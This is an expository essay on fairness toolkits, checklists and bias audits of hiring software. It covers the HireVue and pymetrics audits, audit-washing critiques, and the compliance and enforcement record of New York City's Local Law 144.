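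It is harder to say whether the data scientists in the census study showed automation bias. The term implies that people would have checked more carefully without the machine, and Skitka and her colleagues could show this because some of their students had no aid. Kaur and colleagues had no such group, so the seven people who missed the spike at age 38 might have missed it without the tool too. Two of the 11 under-used their tool, one after deciding that its scores made no sense. The Delft novices checked more for unfairness after they had a toolkit than before, so the six who accepted its metrics uncritically were not giving up a better method.

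### Checklists and datasheets

Some tools are meant to start an investigation. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 practitioners about how they dealt with fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted one. In 27 workshops, 38 practitioners then marked the items they found easy or difficult, suggested changes and sketched how their own teams might use the list. The researchers revised the checklist after each of two rounds of workshops.

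The resulting checklist covers a system from the first idea to its use by customers. One early item is to "scrutinize system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups", including stereotyping and denigration, which Fairlearn's metrics would not detect. Other items are to consult the people a system might affect and to keep monitoring it after launch. Most earlier checklists on AI ethics consisted of yes-or-no questions. This one has no thresholds, and teams define their own fairness criteria.

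Practitioners had asked for this openness. Several feared that a checklist would make it seem that a team could guarantee fairness by following a procedure. One recalled colleagues who had completed a software security checklist and wrongly assumed they were safe. Another predicted that teams would game any item with a numerical target.

The practitioners also thought that a checklist could protect people who raise concerns. Fairness work in their companies depended on a few committed individuals, who risked a reputation for slowing everyone down. "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something," one of them explained. If an official checklist has the team discuss possible harms at a certain stage, nobody has to risk that reputation by bringing them up unprompted. A toolkit doesn't obviously provide the same protection, particularly when it has just reported no problems.

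Practitioners expected these benefits, but Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether teams with the checklist found more harm than teams without it. The participants also doubted that they could carry out some of the most valuable items. Most thought it would be hard to get the views of affected people because their teams lacked the resources or methods, and several said the same about monitoring fairness after launch. A team in that position may well tick the item without doing the work.

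There is some evidence that datasheets have an effect. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. In 2021, Karen Boyd published a study of engineers who worked with datasheets. According to Deng and colleagues, she found that such documents could help practitioners discover and understand problems in training data and make ethical decisions about them. Balayn and colleagues cite her work as evidence that people find more harms with this kind of support than without it.

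However, people who notice a problem may not act on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, divides what she calls ethical sensitivity into noticing the socially important aspects of one's work, analysing them and acting on them. An engineer might learn from a datasheet that nobody in a set of photographs had agreed to appear in it, be troubled by this, and train the model anyway because no other data was available. A team also uses a datasheet much earlier than it receives an audit pass, before it has built anything it wants to release.

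### A field experiment with reminders and guidance

The largest experiment on how engineers respond to such prompts did not use a toolkit. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details like those on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. The trial was scheduled to run from May 2019 to January 2020, according to its registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019).

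The researchers knew how 20,000 other people had actually scored on a mathematics test, so they could check every algorithm against the truth. They also fed the algorithms pairs of candidates who differed only in gender. They had randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

| Training data | Extra help | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
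| Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not through less bias |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative data | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

Prediction errors can be erratic or lean consistently in one direction. The reminder mainly reduced erratic errors. It may have made engineers more careful in general without helping them find this particular fault. The technical paper explained how to find it, but the group that received the paper produced worse algorithms overall than the group that received only the reminder. Engineers who understood the paper's advice did reduce bias, although they may already have been better engineers.

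Better data helped most, and Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of its benefit to effort. Engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to performance bonuses. According to the researchers, this was because an extra hour of work achieved more when the data was good. If effort depends on what people expect another hour to achieve, passing an audit could reduce it by making further searching seem less worthwhile. The experiment didn't test this, and its engineers were trying to make accurate predictions for a grade or a fee, while people looking for harm may have other motives.

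### Later work

All the practitioner sessions described so far in this section took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, and the participants wrote or copied the code themselves. A developer today might ask an AI assistant to write the fairness check and never see the example code from which it took the choice of metric and groups. That could make uncritical copying worse, or the assistant might prompt developers to consider questions that the participants in 2022 did not.

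In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners to find out why people adopt fairness toolkits. People who expected a toolkit to be useful were more likely to intend to use one, but actual use depended mostly on habit (standardized coefficient 0.54, compared with 0.16 for intention). Encouragement from colleagues and support from the organization had no significant effect once the model controlled for the other factors.

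Using a toolkit out of habit could help or hinder the search for harm. A team that does so will at least check systems it would otherwise have ignored, but people who run a toolkit automatically are less likely to ask whether its metric suits the system. Voria and colleagues asked how often people used toolkits, not what they did with the results. Because they surveyed people at only one time, they also can't establish that habit causes use, and frequent users will naturally describe their use as a habit.

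In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and Gadiraju (2025) studied harms that toolkits leave out, such as inappropriate datasets, badly defined tasks and the energy that models consume. They found that developers had misconceptions about these harms and no common standard for which ones to worry about or how to address them. This suggests that managers can't assume staff will cover whatever a toolkit misses, because one developer may think of energy use and another may not. The study shares two authors with the Delft study and also draws on 30 interviews, possibly the same ones, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

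### When a tool prompts more searching

The effect of a score or an open question probably depends as much on what people were doing beforehand as on the format. A score can lead someone who wasn't checking at all to do more, but it can also lead someone who was already checking to stop early. Several Delft participants stopped once they had a passing score, and a question such as "who might this hurt?" has no passing value. But fairness metrics, which are also scores, got the Delft novices to think about unfairness for the first time. Open-ended prompts also had mixed results. The reminder in the field experiment was open-ended and did little about bias. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, every participant had the same open task, but those who read generic stories about AI harm added few new kinds of harm. No one has tested the two formats directly by giving a score to one group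 of practitioners and an open question to a comparable group.

Experience also matters, though some kinds help more than others. In the census study, people who had worked with machine learning for longer rated the model as less ready. In Delft, three participants with long experience of machine learning but no background in fairness compared results across groups of patients unprompted. By contrast, four participants who had taken ethics courses that included toolkits did not reflect on any harm during the interview. Familiarity can also make people overconfident, as it seems to have done among users of the FairAware dashboard.

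The clearest contrast in the Delft study is between participants who learned about fairness from other people and those who learned mainly from code. All ten participants who had learned largely through contact with researchers or with teams from several disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. One participant's company had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, where she taught that building fairness into code achieves nothing if the people using it don't understand what they are doing. Curious or conscientious people may seek out such conversations, so the contrast doesn't prove that talking made them more careful. Many practitioners would welcome the chance to talk to others, however. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 21 of 27 respondents said they would involve legal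 or regulatory experts in a fairness problem.

The field experiment suggests why a second person might help even if neither person is especially vigilant. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased algorithms. All six women in the Delft study were critical of their own methods, but six is a small number. In the experiment, however, algorithms written by different men tended to make the same errors, while a man's and a woman's made different ones, so averaging across genders improved the predictions. A colleague who makes different mistakes can catch a problem that the first person missed, if the first person still asks for help after getting a pass.

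## How organizations turn a test result into approval and publicity

The person who runs a toolkit seldom decides alone whether to release the system or pay for more investigation. Managers and reviewers usually work from a summary, and customers may see only one sentence of it. Each time someone shortens the result, they can drop details that would have helped the next person decide where to look.

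### From the figures to the release decision

The American company pymetrics sold employers software that screened job applicants by how they played a set of online games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes how the company approved each model in 2020. A data scientist trained the model to pick out applicants who played like the client's most successful employees, then tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their sex and race. The lowest group's impact ratio (its pass rate divided by the highest group's) had to be at least four-fifths. If it wasn't, the data scientist looked for a combination of game features that met the threshold. The data scientist then completed a checklist of more than 100 questions, copying in the main figures and explaining any departure from the usual procedure. A second data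 scientist reviewed the work before release.

The person building the model also ran the test, but a colleague saw the figures and not just the word "pass". Wilson and colleagues thought this gave reasonable protection against carelessness, although the software would not have stopped anyone from uploading an untested model. In its documents for prospective clients, the company stated more simply that every model it deployed complied with the four-fifths rule. That assurance was the same for a ratio of 0.81 as for 0.99, so a client with no other information could not tell which model deserved a closer look.

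HireVue, which sells video interviews and tests for job applicants, kept a category between pass and fail. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), HireVue would not release an assessment if its tests found adverse impact that was both large and statistically significant. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, HireVue advised clients not to reject anyone based on the assessment, and it monitored the system, adjusted it or gathered more data. With only two categories, some unclear cases would have become passes, and nobody would have had a reason to gather more data on them.

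Neither company has published what it spent on looking for harm before and after passing an audit, but interview studies describe who controls the money. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about responsible-AI work in their companies for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said the work began in response to outside pressure, such as bad press, and counted for little when managers judged performance. In such a company, a pass could end the pressure and therefore the funding, whatever the analyst thought of the remaining risk. This is an inference from what practitioners said about incentives, since the interviewers did not compare budgets.

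AI ethics toolkits give an analyst little help in arguing for more time. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 of them and found little guidance on dealing with power inside organizations, such as how to persuade a manager who wants to launch. The analyst has to make that case alone to a manager who can cite the passed audit. Wong and his colleagues studied the toolkits and not how companies used them, so they could not say how often analysts lose this argument.

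### The HireVue and pymetrics audits

Both companies also paid outsiders to audit their systems in 2020. A privacy group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 about HireVue's use of AI to assess video interviews (Fortune, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University.

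| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | One use of the product: ready-made assessments for early-career applicants | How the company built and tested its standard models before release |
| How they examined it | Interviews with staff, a client, candidates' advocates and a fairness researcher, plus a review of documents | Reading the source code, trying to trick it into approving a biased model, and statistical tests |
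| What they left out | Assessments customized for a client, and whether HireVue really made the changes it reported | Tests on real applicants after release, combinations of race and sex, and whether the games predict job performance |
| Conclusion | The assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | Passed, subject to the stated limitations |

In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's favourable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". But ORCAA had warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", because it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, defended the company in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), saying that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, that this use overlapped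 substantially with the assessments most candidates take, and that anyone could read the report. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers first had to sign a legal agreement.

O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. ORCAA's report defended the narrow scope, arguing that difficult cases are more instructive, and credited HireVue for volunteering. Liz O'Sullivan of the monitoring company Arthur called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but objected to HireVue using it for marketing.

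The audit did lead HireVue to look somewhat further for harm. HireVue was sending human reviewers the roughly 5% of videos that contained too little speech to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these automatically, which closed the gap in human review rates. This may not have helped the candidates, since equal rates of human review do not guarantee fair scores. The audit had less to do with the end of facial analysis, which HireVue had begun phasing out beforehand.

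At pymetrics, the auditors agreed by contract not to question the four-fifths rule, how the company calculated it, or which groups it compared. They defended these limits by saying that the rule and the groups came from US regulators. They also took unusual care to protect their independence. Northeastern received the money as a grant before the auditors delivered any findings, and the auditors kept their methods secret from the company. They could publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem, and they put the contract and budget online.

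Some qualifications were still easy to miss. Wilson and three colleagues removed the section on model training from a fuller report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, at the company's request. They wrote in the summary that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". They had established this for the reference group and referred readers to the limitations, but anyone who read only that sentence could easily have thought it covered real applicants.

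The results for real applicants were worse. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed the software's recommendations on about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. They then tested each position separately, as the federal guidelines do. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 136 showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 82 (10.6%) still did after a correction for the number of tests. About 26% of Black candidates' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

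The comparison with the audit is not exact. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score as the cut-off, while the company's own tests used percentiles, and some of the models dated from before the audit. Wilson and colleagues had warned that the reference group might not resemble real applicants. They thought the risk acceptable because pymetrics said it retested its models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed. But the audit did not cover those retests, so the auditors relied on a check they had not examined.

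### Decoupling, ritual and symbolic compliance

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt procedures because outsiders consider them proper, then shield their daily work from those procedures. If companies treat audits this way, neither passing nor failing should change how carefully they look for harm.

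This description fits pymetrics poorly, because the four-fifths test helped determine which of the company's models went ahead. When Wilson and colleagues fed its software deliberately distorted data, every route through the code led to the test, and no biased model passed it.

Michael Power's account in *The Audit Society* (1997) fits better. Power argued that auditors need something they can check, so organizations build systems of internal control, and auditors examine those systems instead of the work itself. Auditing then becomes a ritual that produces comfort. If Power is right, effort will move towards whatever an auditor can verify. At pymetrics, the auditors verified that the company ran its test correctly but did not examine what happened to applicants. Power also expected failed audits to lead to demands for more auditing instead of doubts about it, and most critics of AI audits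 call for better ones. Those critics may be right, so this is only weak support for his theory.

According to Lauren Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, employers create visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures because discrimination law does not spell out what they must do to comply. Lawyers and then judges come to accept these structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they work. Edelman and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with 1,024 federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Those cases concerned personnel procedures, not software. Applied to audits, the theory predicts that companies will stop looking for harm once they have done enough to satisfy a court.

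AI auditing shows signs of this. In NYU Tandon's *Workplace AI vendors, employers rush to set bias auditing bar*, the researcher Mona Sloane describes a race to set the standard for audits by carrying them out before any government agency defines one. The law can also limit what an audit looks for, as it did with pymetrics. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company was interested in checking combinations of race and sex, which could reveal, for example, that a model was unfair to Black women. But regulators did not recognize such combinations, and pymetrics might have faced a legal challenge if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations, so everyone agreed to leave these checks out.

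### The legal risk of finding something

A company that documents a harm may also create evidence that it knew about the harm. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers fear finding a problem they cannot fix and losing "plausible deniability". She is repeating what lawyers told her, and she sells audits, but her account may be more credible because it is unflattering to her potential customers.

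The earlier rule for deciding whether to buy another review, $p \times r \times B > C$, left this out. If $L$ is the extra legal cost of having documented a harm, the company will buy the review only when

$$p \times r \times (B - L) > C$$

In the earlier example, a $50,000 review that could save $1 million was worth about $100,000 after a pass. If documenting the harm adds $600,000 to the expected legal bill, the review is worth about $40,000 to the company, less than it costs, so the company would rather skip it. The people the system harms would still gain as much from the review as before.

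Companies have this incentive even before their first audit, and O'Neil's example is of companies that refuse one. A pass probably strengthens the incentive, because the company then has a favourable document that another review could contradict. But a company that finds a harm early and can fix it may avoid a lawsuit. In that case $L$ is negative, and the lawyers should want the review.

Lawyers can also have the search for harm done confidentially. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm, Luminos.Law, that markets much of its audit work as "privileged and confidential". A company could therefore keep searching after passing an automated audit without outsiders knowing, so a lack of published audits is poor evidence that it has stopped.

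### The audit-washing argument

The charge that companies use weak audits to look responsible gets its fullest treatment in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Goodman and Trehu (2022). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no agreement on what an AI audit is, who may carry one out or what it must cover.
2. A company can therefore arrange an audit that is narrow or not fully independent.
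3. Outsiders cannot easily tell such an audit from a thorough one, so they give the company credit it has not earned.
4. The credit takes attention away from the remaining harms, and the company has less reason to deal with them.

Goodman and Trehu conclude that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst helps excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. They welcome audits in principle but say this risk will last until standards and auditors' independence improve.

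Auditors have no agreed standards. According to The Markup, ORCAA did not look at HireVue's code or training data, while the Northeastern team spent most of its time on code and data and interviewed no job candidates. Both audited companies could still announce that an independent auditor had approved their product. Ryan Carrier, whose organization certifies auditors, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without standards such reports were "a consulting gig".

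There is less evidence that companies deliberately arrange weak audits. HireVue says the narrow scope was the auditor's idea. The pymetrics contract ruled out certain questions, but the auditors published it. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup that she had turned down work because companies demanded to review her audits before publication. So some companies try to control the result, though nobody has counted how many.

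The HireVue case partly contradicts the claim that outsiders cannot tell the difference. Fast Company, VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review accused the company of mischaracterizing the audit. No one appears to have asked the employers who were buying the software whether they noticed. Goodman and Trehu also cite research by Chris Hoofnagle on the privacy assessments that US regulators require of some companies. Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which several courts ruled against its services. This is good evidence that a clean assessment can coexist with bad conduct, but it doesn't establish that the assessment made anyone less careful.

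The last step, from unearned credit to less effort, has the weakest support. When HireVue published its result, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) announced plans for more audits. HireVue hired another outside auditor in 2023, although by then New York City required bias audits of hiring software. After its pass, pymetrics let Bommasani and colleagues analyse its records under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their work. A company trying to avoid further scrutiny would be unlikely to do that. Nobody knows what either company would have done without a pass, but neither case clearly shows a pass reducing a company's effort to look for harm.

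Companies can also ignore a bad result. Goodman and Trehu describe a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned under pressure from Congress and campaigners. In 2020 the auditors severely criticized the company's decisions on hate speech and voting misinformation. Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals but said the company would not make every change. If a company can turn down some of its auditors' proposals after such a public failure, stricter tests alone will not make it look harder for harm.

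### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. Only some of these audits led to changes to the system or its owner's behaviour. The clearest successes came from outsiders who publicized their findings or went to court. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, helped to reverse the use of an algorithm that had graded British school leavers and to stop another that sorted UK visa applications. The review found that one consultancy, ORCAA, had set precedents for policy, but that the effects of consultancies' audits were otherwise unclear or unstated.

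This comparison probably makes outsiders look more effective than they are. They choose targets they already suspect and have good reason to publicize their successes, while consultancies often cannot discuss their clients. Birhane and colleagues counted any documented consequence, including media coverage, and did not measure how hard a company looked for harm afterwards. Their review is decent evidence that public pressure gets results, but it does not establish that audits paid for by the company achieve nothing.

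Defenders of such audits can reply that even a narrow audit creates records, gives concerned employees something to cite and commits the company to a standard. ORCAA's report lists four steps that HireVue had completed since the audit, five in progress and five planned. A journalist could later ask about their progress, and a data scientist at HireVue could cite the list when asking for time to finish the work. No published follow-up shows whether either happened. The case for a public standard is stronger, because pymetrics had accepted the four-fifths rule as the right test, and Bommasani and colleagues could therefore judge the company by a rule it had no grounds to dispute.

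Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that inadequate audits can be worse than none. They worry about companies that test a system during development, fix whatever the test finds and test again until it passes. The final record then contains only a pass, and people may become complacent about problems the company has merely covered up. They want auditors to report every failure, including those the company has since fixed, and argue that an audit nobody can fail does not serve its full purpose. They rely on reasoning and comparisons with industries such as aviation and finance, and have no data on whether complacency follows.

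The HireVue audit is open to this criticism. ORCAA wrote that its "areas of concern" did not mean that HireVue had failed to meet any widely agreed standard, and it is hard to say what would have counted as failing. The pymetrics auditors could have failed the company, but its data scientists chose models partly by their performance on a reference group and then released them because they passed on that same group. The group had more than 10,000 people, so few models would have passed by luck alone, and the greater danger was that real applicants would differ from the reference group.

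Manheim and colleagues recommend auditing the whole process of building a system as well as the finished product. The Northeastern team audited pymetrics' process, found it sound, and still missed the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later measured. But Manheim and colleagues would also audit monitoring after release, which the Northeastern team did not.

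## What happened when New York City required bias audits

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their 2020 audits and helped set the terms, but since July 2023 New York City has required employers to arrange a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. It was the first such requirement for commercial systems anywhere, and it could have produced large-scale evidence of what employers do after passing an audit. But few employers published an audit, and nobody had to act on the results, so the evidence is mostly about how employers avoid audits.

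### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires the bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

An employer first decides whether the law covers its software. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, DCWP says a tool does this if its output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each. If the employer keeps the same software but lowers the score's weight to 35% and raises one interview's to 35%,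 it no longer needs an audit.

An employer covered by the law then hires an independent auditor, someone with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. According to DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies must ensure that the audit happens. Software vendors have no such duty, although they usually control the data an auditor needs.

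The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which the pymetrics audit had left out. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median and compares those shares. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer then posts a summary on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. Breaking these rules can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

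The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so employers don't officially pass or fail the audit and don't have to act on the result. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibits it. Employers still care about the four-fifths rule because of federal law. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, nine of whom described four-fifths as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients.

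Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) work at BABL AI, which carries out audits under the law. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, they argue that an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people can act on it. But as long as the law sets no threshold for disparities, a pass could certify only that the employer had measured and disclosed them properly, however large they were.

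### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

About ten weeks after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding only five companies that had published audit results. Wright and colleagues (2024) described a larger search that autumn in *Null Compliance*. They had 155 Cornell students look through employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops.

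Wright and colleagues explain why these results don't show that some 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be waiting for an auditor. It might have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or received the results and kept them private. An employer with no visible notice might be emailing notices to candidates. Some of these employers are complying and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

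The audits that employers published looked reassuring. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

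Selective publication could produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 30% of the employers with good results publish them but only 5% of the others do, the public sees 18 good audits and two bad ones. Anyone relying on those 20 audits would conclude that one tool in ten scores below 0.8, when the true figure is four in ten.

Employers have a financial reason to publish selectively. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for failing to comply at $547,500 a year, but publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Companies' lawyers had the same worry about voluntary audits, according to Cathy O'Neil. The federal government's retreat from the four-fifths rule in 2026 may have reduced this risk, though applicants can still sue.

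A later and fuller collection contains more unfavourable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. The gap between this and the earlier result is smaller than it appears, because the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues studied had about 30 ratios each, and nine low ratios scattered among them at random would put at least one in about half of the reports. Employers therefore publish some unfavourable figures, and selective publication, if it is common, is far from complete.

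### What auditors ran into

The scope of the audit requirement was a problem from the start. When the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) asked for comments on its final draft of the rules, civil-society groups often wanted the phrase "substantially assist" removed because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Software makers and other businesses wanted to keep the phrase, and DCWP kept it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the first hurdle with clients was often whether an audit was a good use of resources.

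Even a willing employer might not have the data. Some software makers were reluctant to release information they considered sensitive or a trade secret, and non-disclosure agreements could also block access. Some employers had never recorded candidates' sex or ethnicity and took this to mean that bias was impossible. One employer with no data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is about half female.

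Auditors also had a lot of freedom. One interviewee pointed out that the rules contain almost nothing about sampling, so a bad-faith auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results. Interviewees disagreed about whether an independent auditor may also advise the client on fixing problems, and in some early cases another department of the employer's company did the audit. This makes it hard to know what a published ratio represents, even when everyone involved tried to follow the law.

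### What a compliant audit can miss

The Barcelona-founded audit firm Eticas turned the law's requirements into software. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say their program costs a fraction as much as a manual audit. While writing it, they also found several gaps in the rules. The law does not specify where or when the data must come from, and the mix of candidates in some published audits suggested that the data came from outside New York. They propose requiring records from New York hiring in the previous 12 months. They also note that the program depends on data supplied by the client, and they want regulators to re-examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth.

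Eticas describes the program as a "lite" version of its main product, which measures more, so it benefits commercially if readers decide that the legal minimum is inadequate. But Gerchick and colleagues, who work at universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, make several of the same criticisms. Eticas does not report whether its clients spent the savings on investigating further.

#### Scores above the median

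For tools that score candidates, the law's metric can hide a large disparity. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) describes two groups whose scores both centre on 50 but are spread differently. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. In one case, the standard deviations (a measure of spread) are 6 and 14. If an employer interviews only people who score above 60, it will interview about 24% of the more spread-out group and 5% of the other, a ratio of about 0.2.

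Filippi and colleagues also tested the official metric, which uses the median score as the cut-off, on 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with ten different models. The company itself accepted scores of 50 or more out of 100. For each model, the researchers calculated impact ratios by sex and by ethnicity at both cut-offs, which gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the two cut-offs led to the same conclusion about whether any group's ratio fell below four-fifths. In three of the other four, a group's ratio fell below four-fifths at the company's cut-off but not at the median, so an employer relying on the official metric would have overlooked the problem.

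The researchers work at Holistic AI, one of the firms that most often carries out these audits, and they propose two metrics. One is the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8.

#### Missing and invented data

In the collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the most extreme selection rates possible for each group. If $n$ applicants are known to belong to a group, $s$ of them advance, and $x$ applicants have not given their details, then

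$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

If 40 of 100 known Hispanic applicants advance, compared with 50% of the most successful group, the published ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their ethnicity, the true rate for Hispanic applicants could be from 40/150 to 90/150, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The method assumes that everyone with missing details belongs to a single group, which is unlikely. If those applicants instead had a mix of groups similar to that of the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

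The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats anyone.

#### Testing for the cause of a disparity

Even an accurate impact ratio doesn't show why groups fare differently. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, a long-outdated language model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants got one of the top two ratings more often. The ratios could not show whether the model was biased or the applicants differed in their qualifications.

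The researchers therefore changed the names and pronouns in each application to suggest a different race or sex, and asked eight models to rate the altered versions. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to applications with female names, and most did the same for names suggesting a racial minority. An employer that wanted to look further after an audit could run this kind of experiment on its own software. The auditor would need to submit their own applications. Local Law 144 does not require employers to give auditors access to do this, which Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider the minimum for a meaningful audit.

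### Enforcement

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but candidates cannot easily complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the review covered July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance.

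According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one. The gap suggests that DCWP was not looking very hard. It does not establish that half the companies were breaking the law, because the violations were only potential and one company could account for several. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The Cornell students had run into much the same problem.

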